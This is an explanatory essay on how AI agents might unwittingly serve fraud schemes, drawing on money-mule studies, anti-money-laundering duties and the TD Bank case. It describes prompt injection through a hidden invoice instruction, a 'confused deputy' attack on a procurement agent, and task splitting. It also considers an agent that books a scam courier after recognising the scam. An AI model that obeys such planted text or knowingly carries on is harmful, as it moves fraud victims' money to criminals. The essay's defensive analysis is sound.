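# Could AI Agents Become Unwitting Intermediaries in Criminal Schemes?

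## What an unwitting intermediary is

An unwitting intermediary is someone who carries out or passes on part of a crime without knowing what that part is for. Criminals have long relied on such people. The best-studied example is the money mule, a person who moves the proceeds of crime on behalf of criminals. The FBI's *Money Mules* classifies mules as unwitting, witting or complicit. Companies now sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An agent could in principle become an unwitting intermediary while doing such tasks for its users.

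In March 2024 an Uber driver in Ohio, Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, went to a house in South Charleston to collect a package. Scammers had been calling the resident, William Brock, then 81, threatening him and demanding $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. Brock thought she was one of the scammers and shot her six times. She knew nothing of the calls, according to investigators cited in WOSU's *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* (2026). A jury convicted Brock of murder, and he was sentenced to 21 years to life, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026). After the verdict, the prosecutor said the scammers were still at large.

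Hall's errand looked like any other delivery, but the police already knew this kind of scam. The FBI had warned of callers who pose as a grandchild under arrest, or as the grandchild's lawyer, and then send a courier, sometimes a ride-share driver, to collect the bail money. Between January 2020 and June 2021, more than 90 victims told the FBI's complaint centre that someone had collected money from their home, with losses of over $3.6 million. Uber was also better placed than Hall to find out who had sent her, because it held the account used to book the trip. Fortune (2024) reported that Uber banned the account and helped investigators look into it, but this was after Hall's death.

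If the scammer had asked an AI agent to book a driver to collect a package at one address and take it to another, the agent would have opened the ride service's website, entered the addresses and paid. The request would have included all the details needed for the booking without mentioning the telephone calls. Hall would still have driven to the house, and the agent would have been one step further removed from the crime than she was.

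### What an agent is and what it has to go on

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, code, email or a payment account. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used four criteria instead of proposing a new definition. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks of more than one kind. In practice, the second criterion meant making at least three tool calls on its own. A chatbot that only explains how to book a courier would not qualify.

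Most agents are built around a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the other parts as tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The model receives a task and chooses an action, such as opening a page. The surrounding software performs the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is done. How often a person checks on the agent varies a good deal. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that ran from start to finish with no way for the user to step in, and business agents that an incoming email could trigger with nobody present. Other browser agents stopped for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying.

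An agent answers to several parties at once. OpenAI's models can receive instructions from the company, from developers who build on the models and from users, and a "chain of command" determines which instructions prevail in a conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, sets out a similar arrangement and calls the businesses that build on Claude "operators". Anything else that enters the conversation, such as a web page or a search result, counts as information rather than as instructions to follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there but not simply carry them out. No physical barrier enforces this rule. The email and the user's request both reach the model as text, and a model can mistake one for the other.

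Agents also usually aren't told the reasons for their instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, much as a new employee would. Its example is an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for a prediction of delays. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. This approach seems sensible, since few people would tolerate an assistant that demanded a justification for every booking. It also means that an agent will treat a low-risk errand the same way whether the undisclosed reason for it is criminal or ordinary.

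The agent relies on its context, the material the model processes when it chooses an action. The context normally holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the steps so far and whatever the tools have returned. Some agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. The context does not normally include what the same person is doing through a second account, other customers' requests, the telephone call that came before the task or how somebody later uses the output. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often has less background than a human employee would, cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague, and may find deception hard to detect from inside one conversation. The company itself can see patterns across many conversations, much as Uber had a wider view than Hall.

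### Why schemes need intermediaries

The most obvious reason for criminals to use an intermediary is to keep their distance from the crime. The victim meets the courier at the door, and the bank account is in the mule's name, so an investigation tends to start with them and may never reach the organizers.

Intermediaries also have access that the planner lacks. In the reshipping scam that the US Postal Inspection Service (2019) describes, people answer an advertisement for work at home, receive merchandise, repackage it and post it abroad. The criminals need somebody inside the United States to take delivery. Some schemes require labour. Cargo thieves who pose as a legitimate haulage company still need lorries and drivers. According to an FBI alert (2026), they pass loads to "partially unwitting drivers" with altered papers and a changed destination.

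Criminals launder stolen money because they have to account for having it. Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. In placement, the criminal puts the proceeds into the financial system. In layering, the criminal moves them through a series of transactions to obscure where they came from. In integration, the criminal gets the money back as apparently lawful income or property. A money mule who receives a victim's transfer and forwards it carries out one step of the layering.

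The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects AI agents to take over some of this work. FATF (2025) warned that criminals can exploit them. According to Business Standard, its study also raises the possibility that agents could handle layering and integration on their own and operate millions of mule accounts. The International Compliance Association's *AI threats on the horizon* adds mule recruitment to the tasks that agents could automate. These are forecasts, and they mostly concern launderers who set up agents for the purpose, rather than ordinary commercial agents that unwittingly carry out tasks for strangers.

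A criminal who relies on other people risks one of them becoming suspicious and refusing. Anthropic makes this point about seizures of political power, which have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it worries that AI could remove this check by doing their work. A fraud needs far fewer people than a coup, but the same reasoning applies. A money mule, for example, may ask the bank an awkward question. If agents do the same work and balk less often, there is one less point at which a scheme might fail.

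### Three ways to use an agent

**The agent's own user hides the purpose.** The user may give a false reason, give none, or split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless on their own (task splitting). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves. It argues that someone who supplies false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result, and that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of the information available. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them, which it thinks may also help against task splitting. This exercise works well for requests that are dangerous in themselves but helps little in the courier case, because nearly all of the thousand people who want a package collected are honest, and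 the right policy is to book the driver.

**An outsider deceives an agent that works for somebody else.** The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants text in a web page, email or document and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, gives the hypothetical example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner has not clicked on anything malicious or personally approved the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a broader version, called the "confused deputy", in which somebody who lacks authority gets a trusted agent to use its authority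 for them. In their example, an attacker gains control of a minor tool connected to a company's procurement agent. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out these actions.

An agent that pays a false invoice is the victim's own tool. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes a similar case, in which deepfakes of senior executives told a chief financial officer in a video conference to send $25 million to a fraudulent account. An agent that receives money someone else has lost to fraud, and forwards it as its user directs, resembles a money mule. The two transfers might look identical, but in the invoice case the user loses the money and wants to know who will refund it, while in the forwarding case the user may be the criminal, the victim is a stranger, and the pressing question is who should have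 noticed.

**The agent is a middle link that passes work on to people or to other agents.** Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire human "taskers" through online labour platforms. A tasker may not know that the job is part of a crime and may therefore count in law as an innocent agent. Some systems also create sub-agents for parts of a task, and a sub-agent can receive as little as one instruction. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes systems in which every agent has a specialised task and only the combination is criminal. The agent in the middle need not be unwitting itself. In one of Krook's scenarios, the user openly instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and the people they hire may not know about it.

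These routes can overlap. In the imagined version of the Ohio case, the user would have hidden the purpose of Hall's trip from the agent that booked it, and the agent would have passed the errand on to a driver who could not have known the purpose either.

### What "unwitting" means for software

"Unwitting" describes a person's state of mind, and people disagree about whether software has anything like one. Staufer and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without making any claim about consciousness or human-like intention. "Unwitting" can be used the same way if it refers to the information in the agent's context and what the agent did with it.

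Sometimes the purpose is absent from the agent's context, as with the courier booking or a harmful job that somebody has split across separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026), a study of how to detect such splitting, treats the harmful objective T as the union of smaller capabilities, c₁ to cₙ, with a different session supplying each one. T as a whole never appears in any one agent's context. A more capable model would not help much, because it would have nothing from which to infer T. Only someone who can compare sessions or see the outcome could notice the purpose.

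In other cases, the agent had evidence of the criminal purpose but did not infer it. For example, the booking agent might also have access to the scammer's mailbox and, while looking up the address, open a frightened message from the householder about bail money. The agent now has the clue in its context but books the driver anyway. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) suggests a possible reason, since the agents it studied mostly judged a task when they first observed it and rarely reconsidered later. Better training, or a second check before the payment, could plausibly reduce such failures.

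A rough way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether a careful human reader, given the entire context, could have found the criminal purpose. The answer is not always a clear yes or no. One request for a courier gives the reader no evidence of that purpose, but twenty in a session, each to a different pensioner's home, give quite a lot.

An agent that recognises the harm and continues is not unwitting in either sense. If its written reasoning identifies the errand as a probable scam and it books the driver anyway, its error was to continue after reaching that conclusion. Without written reasoning, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the agent recognised the harm or failed to infer it.

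Anthropic's rules for Claude already reflect this distinction. A short list of things Claude must never do is meant for cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action is banned. Claude could contribute "unknowingly" to the same outcomes without breaking a rule. Anthropic also discusses what Claude should do if it discovers, halfway through a task, that an operator is running a massive fraud. The company generally prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone, partly because someone might have planted false evidence to provoke an intervention.

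## How people are recruited as money mules

In 2024, the UK Home Office commissioned the research company Ipsos to ask money mules how they came to move criminal money. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Lived experiences of money muling*, which they describe as one of the first studies to deal directly with mules in the UK. The findings are relevant to AI agents because the recruiters mostly succeeded by controlling what the mule knew about a request, and an agent also depends on what its user tells it.

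### What the Home Office study measured

Ipsos first ran an online survey, inviting 150,000 members of a research panel and advertising on social media. It accepted only people who said they would consider, or had considered, something like moving money through their bank account for a fee. Of the 208 who completed the survey, 99 said that in the past five years they had done at least one of five things the researchers class as muling. Together they described 251 separate activities. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules and eleven professionals who deal with mules (four from law enforcement, five from support organisations and two from banks). Two national polls from early 2024, each of more than 2,000 people, measured what the public knows.

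To find the nine mules, the team contacted 159 people, heard back from 73 and screened 41. Six of those screened turned out to be fraud victims who had never been mules.

The survey sample isn't representative, so its percentages describe only the people who answered. None of the nine interviewees had known they were muling, but the study excluded anyone still involved or facing prosecution, which probably removed many of those who did know. The survey's definition of muling is also broad. One of the five activities was moving money as a favour to a friend or acquaintance for no reward, and respondents weren't asked where the money came from. Some of those favours may have been innocent, and because they always involve someone the respondent knows, they would inflate the study's best-known figure.

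In 201 of the 251 activities (80%), the request came from a friend, relative or romantic partner, including friends and partners whom the respondent knew only online. Acquaintances made another 10% of the requests, and strangers made the rest, sometimes after an introduction. Respondents most often first heard of the opportunity by email (29%) or by text and messaging apps (24%), followed by word of mouth (18%). Online advertisements, direct messages on social media and social media posts each accounted for 8 or 9%. Many of the professionals had thought social media was the main route.

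Most people also have trouble recognising muling from a description. One of the polls gave 2,233 adults three invented scenarios, all of them illegal:

| Scenario | Share who said it was illegal |
|---|---|
| Olivia gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission | 37% |
| Aisha takes a job as a "money transfer agent" and opens a personal account for her employer's transactions | 41% |
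| Harry receives money for someone he met online and sends it to a third party he doesn't know | 61% |

Only 18% identified all three, as did 12% of 16- to 24-year-olds. An AI agent is probably better at this part, since a language model can usually explain what a money mule is.

Involvement was usually short. About a third of the activities (36%) happened once, and everyone the researchers interviewed was out within a month.

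### How many people recruiters approach

The Home Office survey can't show how common recruitment is, because Ipsos had already screened out people who would have nothing to do with muling. Bekkers, Van Houten, Spithoven and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people in the Netherlands aged 16 to 25. Almost one in ten said a recruiter had approached them, and fewer than one in a hundred admitted to having been a mule. These rates are rough, because students gathered most of the answers from their own circles. Most approaches came through platforms such as Snapchat and Instagram, though some came from classmates, friends and acquaintances. Bekkers and Leukfeldt identified 43 Dutch Instagram accounts whose owners were most likely recruiting mules.

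Kingston, Cooper and colleagues found a much higher figure in Britain, in a 2024 report from the University of Central Lancashire and the counter-fraud organisation We Fight Fraud. Recruiters had approached 57.5% of the students surveyed, but the survey covered only about 45 first-year students at one university.

Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud prevention service, keeps a database of the suspected fraud that its members detect and report. Members include banks, retailers and telecoms companies. According to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), they recorded over 22,000 money mule cases in 2025, after a new category for them was introduced. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) gives more than 13,000 cases for the first half of 2026, up 69% on the same months of 2025, and 57% of them involved people under 30. If both releases count the same thing,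 there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and about 14,000 in the second. The number would then have risen during 2025 and levelled off, and part of the rise may reflect members starting to use the new category.

### Two job offers

The annex to the Home Office study describes each of the nine mules under an invented name. One of them, Linda, was aged 25 to 34, had a zero-hours contract and wanted a permanent job she could do from home. After a telephone interview for a post as a translator, she received a contract offering £10 an hour. The company's clients would pay into her bank account, and she would pass the money to her manager after deducting a 3% commission. Linda had never worked as a contractor, so she looked up how contracting worked and decided the arrangement seemed legitimate. She then translated articles about finance research and IT websites. Payments of £50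 to £60 arrived in her account, and she had to send them on once they totalled £160 or £170.

Six days into the job, Linda happened to fill in the Ipsos survey and noticed that the questions described her situation. She and her husband decided to get help. She couldn't reach her bank that evening, so the next morning she tried Citizens Advice. It suggested an employment advice service, which sent her to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre at the time. Action Fraud told her to call her bank and the police. By then the recruiters were threatening her and demanding the remaining money, and she blocked them on her bank's advice. The bank froze her account for a time, so she couldn't pay her bills.

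Josh, in the same age group, had been unemployed for a long time when he found a job as a product distributor on a lesser-known website. His job was to receive stock, deliver it to clients and transfer their payments to the company. Nobody interviewed him. He sent a copy of his passport, his address and his bank details, and within 24 hours money arrived with instructions to send it abroad through Western Union. No stock came, his contact dodged his questions and calls went unanswered, but Josh still went to the post office to make the transfer. While filling in the form, he asked his parents what they thought. They urged him to stop, and he left without sending the money. When he told the recruiters that he wouldn't go on without the products, they reminded him that they knew where he lived. The police advised him to return the money, and he blocked the recruiters everywhere.

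### Why they agreed

Both jobs came with a cover story that made the payments seem ordinary. Linda's was especially convincing because she really did translate documents, and clients would be expected to pay for that. Another interviewee researched the company that had offered her work and found no sign of fraud, because the recruiters had cloned a real business's website. Friends and colleagues who recruited mules could use simpler stories, usually about a problem with their own bank account. Suzanne's friend told her that he needed to receive money from a client and was short of time. She let £2,000 pass through her account that day and kept £500 as a thank-you.

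Small sums also made requests seem ordinary. The interviewee who had worked as a translator said the small payments made her feel relaxed because they seemed about right for the documents. A woman called Kathryn took what she believed was a digital marketing job, and the company "promoted" her through membership levels as her transactions grew from about £10 to over £1,000. But large requests can seem ordinary too. Andrea, a legal adviser, moved £300,000 in one transaction because a colleague said he was having trouble with his bank account. She had no suspicions and declined his offer of payment because she saw the transfer as a favour.

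Jeffreson and colleagues consider trust the most compelling reason for taking part, ahead of money. People who trusted the requester tended not to assess the request. Rachel, an accountant, did see a risk in handing over her bank details, but she trusted the former colleague who asked for them, and she badly needed money for her father's hospital care. A legal adviser and an accountant presumably know more than most people about suspicious payments, but that knowledge didn't protect either of them. Trust can also form at a distance. Harry, who was between 18 and 24, answered a Snapchat post by a rapper he had followed for years and gave the rapper's supposed friend access to a new bank account.

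A dishonest user could exploit the benefit of the doubt that an AI agent normally gives, much as a recruiter can exploit a person's willingness to do a favor for an old colleague.

People also overestimate how well they would resist recruitment. In the student survey, 95.2% said they would refuse to let a social media contact use their account for money. Kingston and colleagues then had student researchers send mock recruitment messages to 30 students, and 20 submitted their information. The students then watched a film about muling, and only two submitted their information in a second round. The film may not explain the drop, since there was no comparison group and the second message may have been easier to spot after the first. The gap between what students said and what they did is harder to dismiss, even with so few students.

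Linda was careful but checked the wrong thing. She researched what a contractor is and how contractors get paid, and the accurate answers reassured her, but she did not establish whether the company existed. Jeffreson and colleagues found that others who answered fake job advertisements also researched the role and neglected to check the employer. An AI agent set up as a bookkeeper could make the same mistake if it carefully checks the amounts and account numbers but does not check whose money it is.

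Recruiters can also keep a mule's attention on the task by giving out instructions one at a time. Simon, one of six former mules interviewed by Kingston and colleagues, opened a business account and registered a company that supposedly built websites or did graphic design, then sold the account details. He knew little about running a company and received each instruction only after finishing the previous one, a process he compared to "a breadcrumb trail". This somewhat resembles task splitting, although Simon saw all of the steps himself.

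Finally, recruiters gave mules little time to reconsider. The first transfer often came within hours or days of the mule's agreement, with daily calls or messages until it was done. Claire, who was supporting two children on several part-time jobs, received money within hours of giving her details to a friend's friend, who stayed on the phone while she forwarded it. Regular contact could build trust as well as pressure. Adam, another former mule in the Lancashire report, said a man rang him at the same time every day and answered all his questions.

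Of the 99 mules in the Home Office survey, 51% reported severe financial stress at the time or within the past five years, compared with 34% of respondents who were willing to mule but hadn't. For isolation or loneliness, the figures were 58% and 47%. These comparisons are limited evidence that such problems lead people into muling, because the survey did not establish which came first. People can also lose their bank account, money and friends as a result of muling.

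### What ended their involvement

Linda and Josh both talked to somebody outside the scheme before they broke off contact. Jeffreson and colleagues found that friends and relatives often helped in this way, by confirming a suspicion that the mule already had. But the second opinion has to be independent. When Kathryn had doubts, her recruiter put her in touch with other "employees" in a WhatsApp group, who reassured her. Her bank had also warned her, but about an investment, and she thought she had a job. She borrowed £40,000, put it into the scheme and couldn't get it out. An AI agent that asked a second agent to check a payment could be falsely reassured in the same way if the second agent had only the first one's account of the job.

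Josh also had time to ask, because he had to go to the post office and fill in a form, and he spoke to his parents while he was doing it. An agent can complete a transfer within seconds of receiving the instruction, so it would have such a pause only if somebody had built one in.

Some mules lost trust when events stopped matching the story they had been told. Josh lost trust because of the missing stock, and others because they were underpaid or never paid. Rachel found out by accident when she went to her bank to discuss paying for her father's care and the staff noticed that money in her account had come from someone other than her former colleague. He gave evasive answers when she confronted him, and the transfers stopped.

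In other cases the bank or the police intervened. Andrea realised something was wrong only when her bank, which has legal duties concerning suspected criminal money, froze her account and the police contacted her. She couldn't access her salary for about a month. Harry's bank emailed him to say it was closing his account, but gave no reason. Another bank then turned him down, also without explanation. His credit report contained the entry "misuse of facilities", a phrase he didn't understand.

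Sometimes the recruiter stopped calling. Claire forwarded two or three payments of around £15,000, kept £2,000 from each and heard nothing more. She never learned where the money went. Suzanne's friend never asked her again. These cases don't fit the assumption, held by police officers in the study, that recruiters use a mule until the authorities notice. Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed no recruiters and could not say why they stopped. In the survey, 30% of the mules said nothing had happened to them as a result, while 13% had lost a bank account and 3% had faced arrest or charges.

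Muling is hard to detect from repeated behaviour when someone does it only once. A bank that waited for a pattern would have missed Suzanne, and a company that runs AI agents could miss a user who asks for a single transfer and never comes back.

### How unwitting are they?

In the FBI's classification, unwitting mules believe they are helping a partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind to what they are doing, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff warn them. Complicit mules know their role, and some advertise their services or recruit others.

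People can move from one class to another. The FBI says witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, but it gives no figures. A support worker in the Home Office study described a lonely client who had moved money for a supposed romantic partner. The client carried on even after their bank explained that this was helping a crime. The support organisation then had to stop working with the client because it now regarded them as a perpetrator. Jamie, a former mule in the Lancashire report, got involved at 15, when he was by his own account naive. He went on to planned frauds that paid for Rolexes and nights out.

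The classes fit cases of coercion less well. Leanne's abusive partner had already cut her off from her family and friends when he told her to move some money for £50. She found the request strange but was afraid of him. He later used her account without her knowledge, and this stopped only when she escaped to her mother's house. Her suspicion might make her a witting mule under the FBI's definition, but that label doesn't reflect how little choice she had.

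People who work on the problem disagree about how much most mules know. Andy McDonald, a former head of the Metropolitan Police fraud squad, writes in the foreword to the Lancashire report that many of today's mules are more aware of their criminal involvement but think of it as fairly minor. In the report itself, Kingston and colleagues are more cautious. They say it is often hard to be certain what a mule understood, because recruiters present the work as a quick way to earn money and advertise it on mainstream platforms. They think even mules who sense that something is wrong don't grasp what muling is or how serious it is, and they want the authorities to treat mules as victims of exploitation. VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025) summarises doctoral research by Luuk Bekkers, who also concludes that young people often don't join knowingly and points to social pressure,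 ignorance and threats.

Police files contain evidence for both views. *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (2020), by Rutger Leukfeldt and Edward Kleemans, uses 112 statements by mules from 14 Dutch investigations into phishing and malware networks. Some mules said there were no real victims, or that the victims should have had better security, which suggests they knew roughly what was going on. Others said they had not realised they were committing an offence.

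Suspects have an obvious reason to claim ignorance to the police. The Home Office interviews have a different bias, because the people who came forward, in return for a donation to charity, mostly felt deceived and wanted to warn others. Both biases would tend to make mules look more innocent than they are. But only 18% of the public could identify all three illegal scenarios, so much of the ignorance is probably real. McDonald and Kingston may also be describing the same people, since someone can suspect that a favour is slightly dodgy without knowing that the money came from a fraud victim.

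Bank staff told the Home Office researchers that they could often distinguish unwitting mules from witting ones by how they responded to an investigation. Unwitting mules answered questions and sent screenshots of their conversations with the recruiter, while those the bank presumed to be witting ignored the investigation or kept changing their story. But silence doesn't reliably show that a mule was witting. Simon never looked at the letters he received from Companies House, the UK's company register, and his friend Rich hid his bank's letters in his bed because he was afraid that his father would find out. The screenshots are better evidence because they show what the recruiter told the mule. The company that runs an AI agent may hold an equivalent record, including every instruction the agent received.

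## What money-laundering rules require of banks

Claire, the Home Office interviewee, forwarded her payments of about £15,000 through an ordinary bank account. Her bank had duties under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules from the day she opened the account. Banks have decades of experience looking for criminal purposes behind instructions that seem ordinary.

Most countries base their rules on the forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which become binding only when a country writes them into its own law. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the main statute, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. British banks follow the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 and the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. EU countries still have separate laws based on common directives, but a single regulation will bind banks across the EU from 10 July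 2027.

### One mule's account

The first duty is customer due diligence. Before opening Claire's account, the bank has to establish who she is, verify her identity with a reliable document such as a passport, and understand what she wants the account for. US banks must use what they learn to build a risk profile of each customer, as FinCEN explains in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. Claire's profile would presumably show modest wages from several employers. These checks would not have exposed her as a mule, because she was who she claimed to be.

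Banks have more to check when the customer is a company, as it was with Simon, the former mule who registered a company and sold its account details. The bank has to identify the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. British banks look for anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. US banks look for anyone with at least 25% of the equity, plus one person who runs the company. Simon's bank would probably have identified him as the owner, since recruiters use people like him to put a genuine name on the paperwork.

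The bank then has to monitor the account. Software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to investigate. One common scenario is money leaving an account soon after it arrives, and Claire's £15,000 payments would fit it well. Linda's translation fees of £50 to £60 would almost certainly not set off an alert. *Identifying and reducing the money laundering risks posed by individuals* (Esoimeme, 2020) suggests that banks concentrate their monitoring on students, newcomers to the country, people who have lost their jobs and others in hardship. That matches the Home Office study's findings on financial stress, but most of these customers are innocent and would face extra scrutiny.

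If the analyst suspects that the money comes from crime, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN in the United States or the National Crime Agency in the UK. The US duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more, and a bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts. A British bank also needs the agency's consent before it moves the suspect money, because otherwise it could commit a laundering offence itself. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend that. This may be why Andrea, who moved £300,000 for a colleague, couldn't access her salary for about a month. In July 2025 the UK raised the limit on payments a bank can make without consent from £1,000 to £3,000, which should make it easier for customers in her position to pay their bills.

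The bank must not tell Claire about the report, in case she warns whoever sent the money. Telling her is known as tipping off, and in the UK it carries up to two years in prison. The ban may explain why Harry's bank gave no reason for closing his account. It also means that a bank may be the first to suspect something but can't tell an unwitting mule, who would stop if she knew. Staff can still ask questions about a payment or warn customers about muling in general.

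Other duties help later investigations. The bank has to keep records of its identity checks and transactions for at least five years. Claire's outgoing payments must also carry the names and account numbers of the sender and recipient, so that investigators can follow the money from bank to bank. The EU's current version of this rule has applied since 30 December 2024. The US rule applies to payments of $3,000 or more, and in November 2026 regulators withdrew proposals to lower this to $250 for some international transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). FATF tightened its own standard in June 2025 and gave countries until the end of 2030 to follow. If the account holder is a money mule, however, the payment details are accurate but lead investigators to the mule.

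### Why suspicion is enough

None of these duties requires the bank to prove a crime. A US bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that money comes from illegal activity. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose if it can find no reasonable explanation. English courts have described suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that something is true. The threshold is low because a bank sees little of a scheme. Claire's bank could see £15,000 enter and leave her account, but it couldn't see who had lost the money or hear the man on the phone to her. The police might be able to connect her account with a victim's complaint.

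The words "reason to suspect" also mean that a bank can't protect itself by not looking. Regulators can punish weak controls without showing that the bank wanted to launder money. In a US civil case the violation has to be "wilful", but FinCEN says that reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough and that the government need not show a bad motive. In Britain, NatWest pleaded guilty in 2021 to failing to monitor a gold dealer's account properly and was fined £264.8 million, although prosecutors did not accuse the bank of taking part in the laundering. The offence of laundering depends much more on what the person moving the money knew.

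### Customers behind another bank

Banks also move money for people who aren't their customers. In an arrangement called correspondent banking, a small foreign bank with no US branch can offer dollar payments by opening an account at a large US bank. When one of the foreign bank's customers pays a supplier in dollars, the US bank carries out the payment without having checked that customer's identity itself. A company that sells AI models to businesses that build agents for their own users is in a similar position.

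FATF's Recommendation 13 asks the US bank to examine the foreign bank's business, reputation and AML controls, rather than repeat the identity checks on every one of the foreign bank's customers. The US bank's senior managers must approve the relationship, and the bank must refuse shell banks, which have no real presence anywhere. US law also requires the bank to assess the laundering risk of each correspondent account and to have procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious activity that passes through it, as FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America sets out.

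Bank of America admitted that it had failed to carry out this due diligence. It also reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) ranks the penalty as the third-largest in the Treasury's history, behind those against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and TD Bank. US regulators found that another bank had not even determined whether it held correspondent accounts for foreign institutions, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

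### The TD Bank case

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to neglect its AML programme, file inaccurate reports and launder money. It was the tenth-largest bank in the United States and the first US bank to plead guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

TD's monitoring software did not check most customer transactions, although the bank's programme looked adequate on paper, with a compliance officer and written policies. From about 2011, the software left out domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, most cheques, and transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, had no automated monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD accepted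 as true. Most of that money was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, but prosecutors identified about $670 million that three laundering networks had moved.

The monitoring TD did carry out was out of date. The bank added no new scenarios from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. In 2017 it introduced Zelle, a service for payments between individuals. Three years later it began to run Zelle payments through two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so Zelle payments effectively couldn't trigger either scenario. AML staff pointed out this gap and others, but managers often refused to act because of what the bank called its "flat cost paradigm", which was supposed to keep each department's budget the same every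 year. TD spent less on its US AML work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person at the counter. Between January 2018 and February 2021, Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, moved about $474 million through TD. He carried cash into branches, deposited it in accounts in other people's names and withdrew it as bank cheques and wire transfers. In July 2020 a security camera in a Manhattan branch photographed him during a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background. TD's reporting form filled in the account holder's name automatically, and 564 reports failed to identify Sze.

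Another network, which claimed to trade in jewellery, deposited over $122 million in cash in one account without setting off any alerts. In 2011, TD had switched off its scenarios for detecting large cash activity by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but it left them off for eleven years. One of them would have produced about 161 alerts on that account.

A third network paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees took bribes to open accounts and hand out debit cards, sometimes more than 50 for a single account. In 2019 the bank's own analysts described the pattern and recommended looking for corrupt insiders. The bank adopted none of their recommendations over the next eighteen months, and executives dropped proposed changes at branches partly because they might spoil the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from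 TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021, although not all of this was necessarily criminal.

Many employees recognized the money laundering. In February 2021 one noticed that Sze's network had bought over $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day and asked how that was not money laundering. A colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". A branch manager had already told supervisors that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. Some staff filed internal reports, but the team that received them was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches that they didn't have to keep reporting the same customer unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was content with Sze's activity. The executive in charge of US AML compliance was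 receiving reports that listed Sze's companies as extreme outliers. She didn't read them carefully because she assumed that colleagues received them too, but she was the only recipient.

Unlike most unwitting mules, the tellers had the evidence and drew the right conclusion, but they couldn't get anyone to act on it. Even when TD decided to close an account, closing it took nearly four months on average. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved a further $5.16 billion through accounts that TD had already decided to close.

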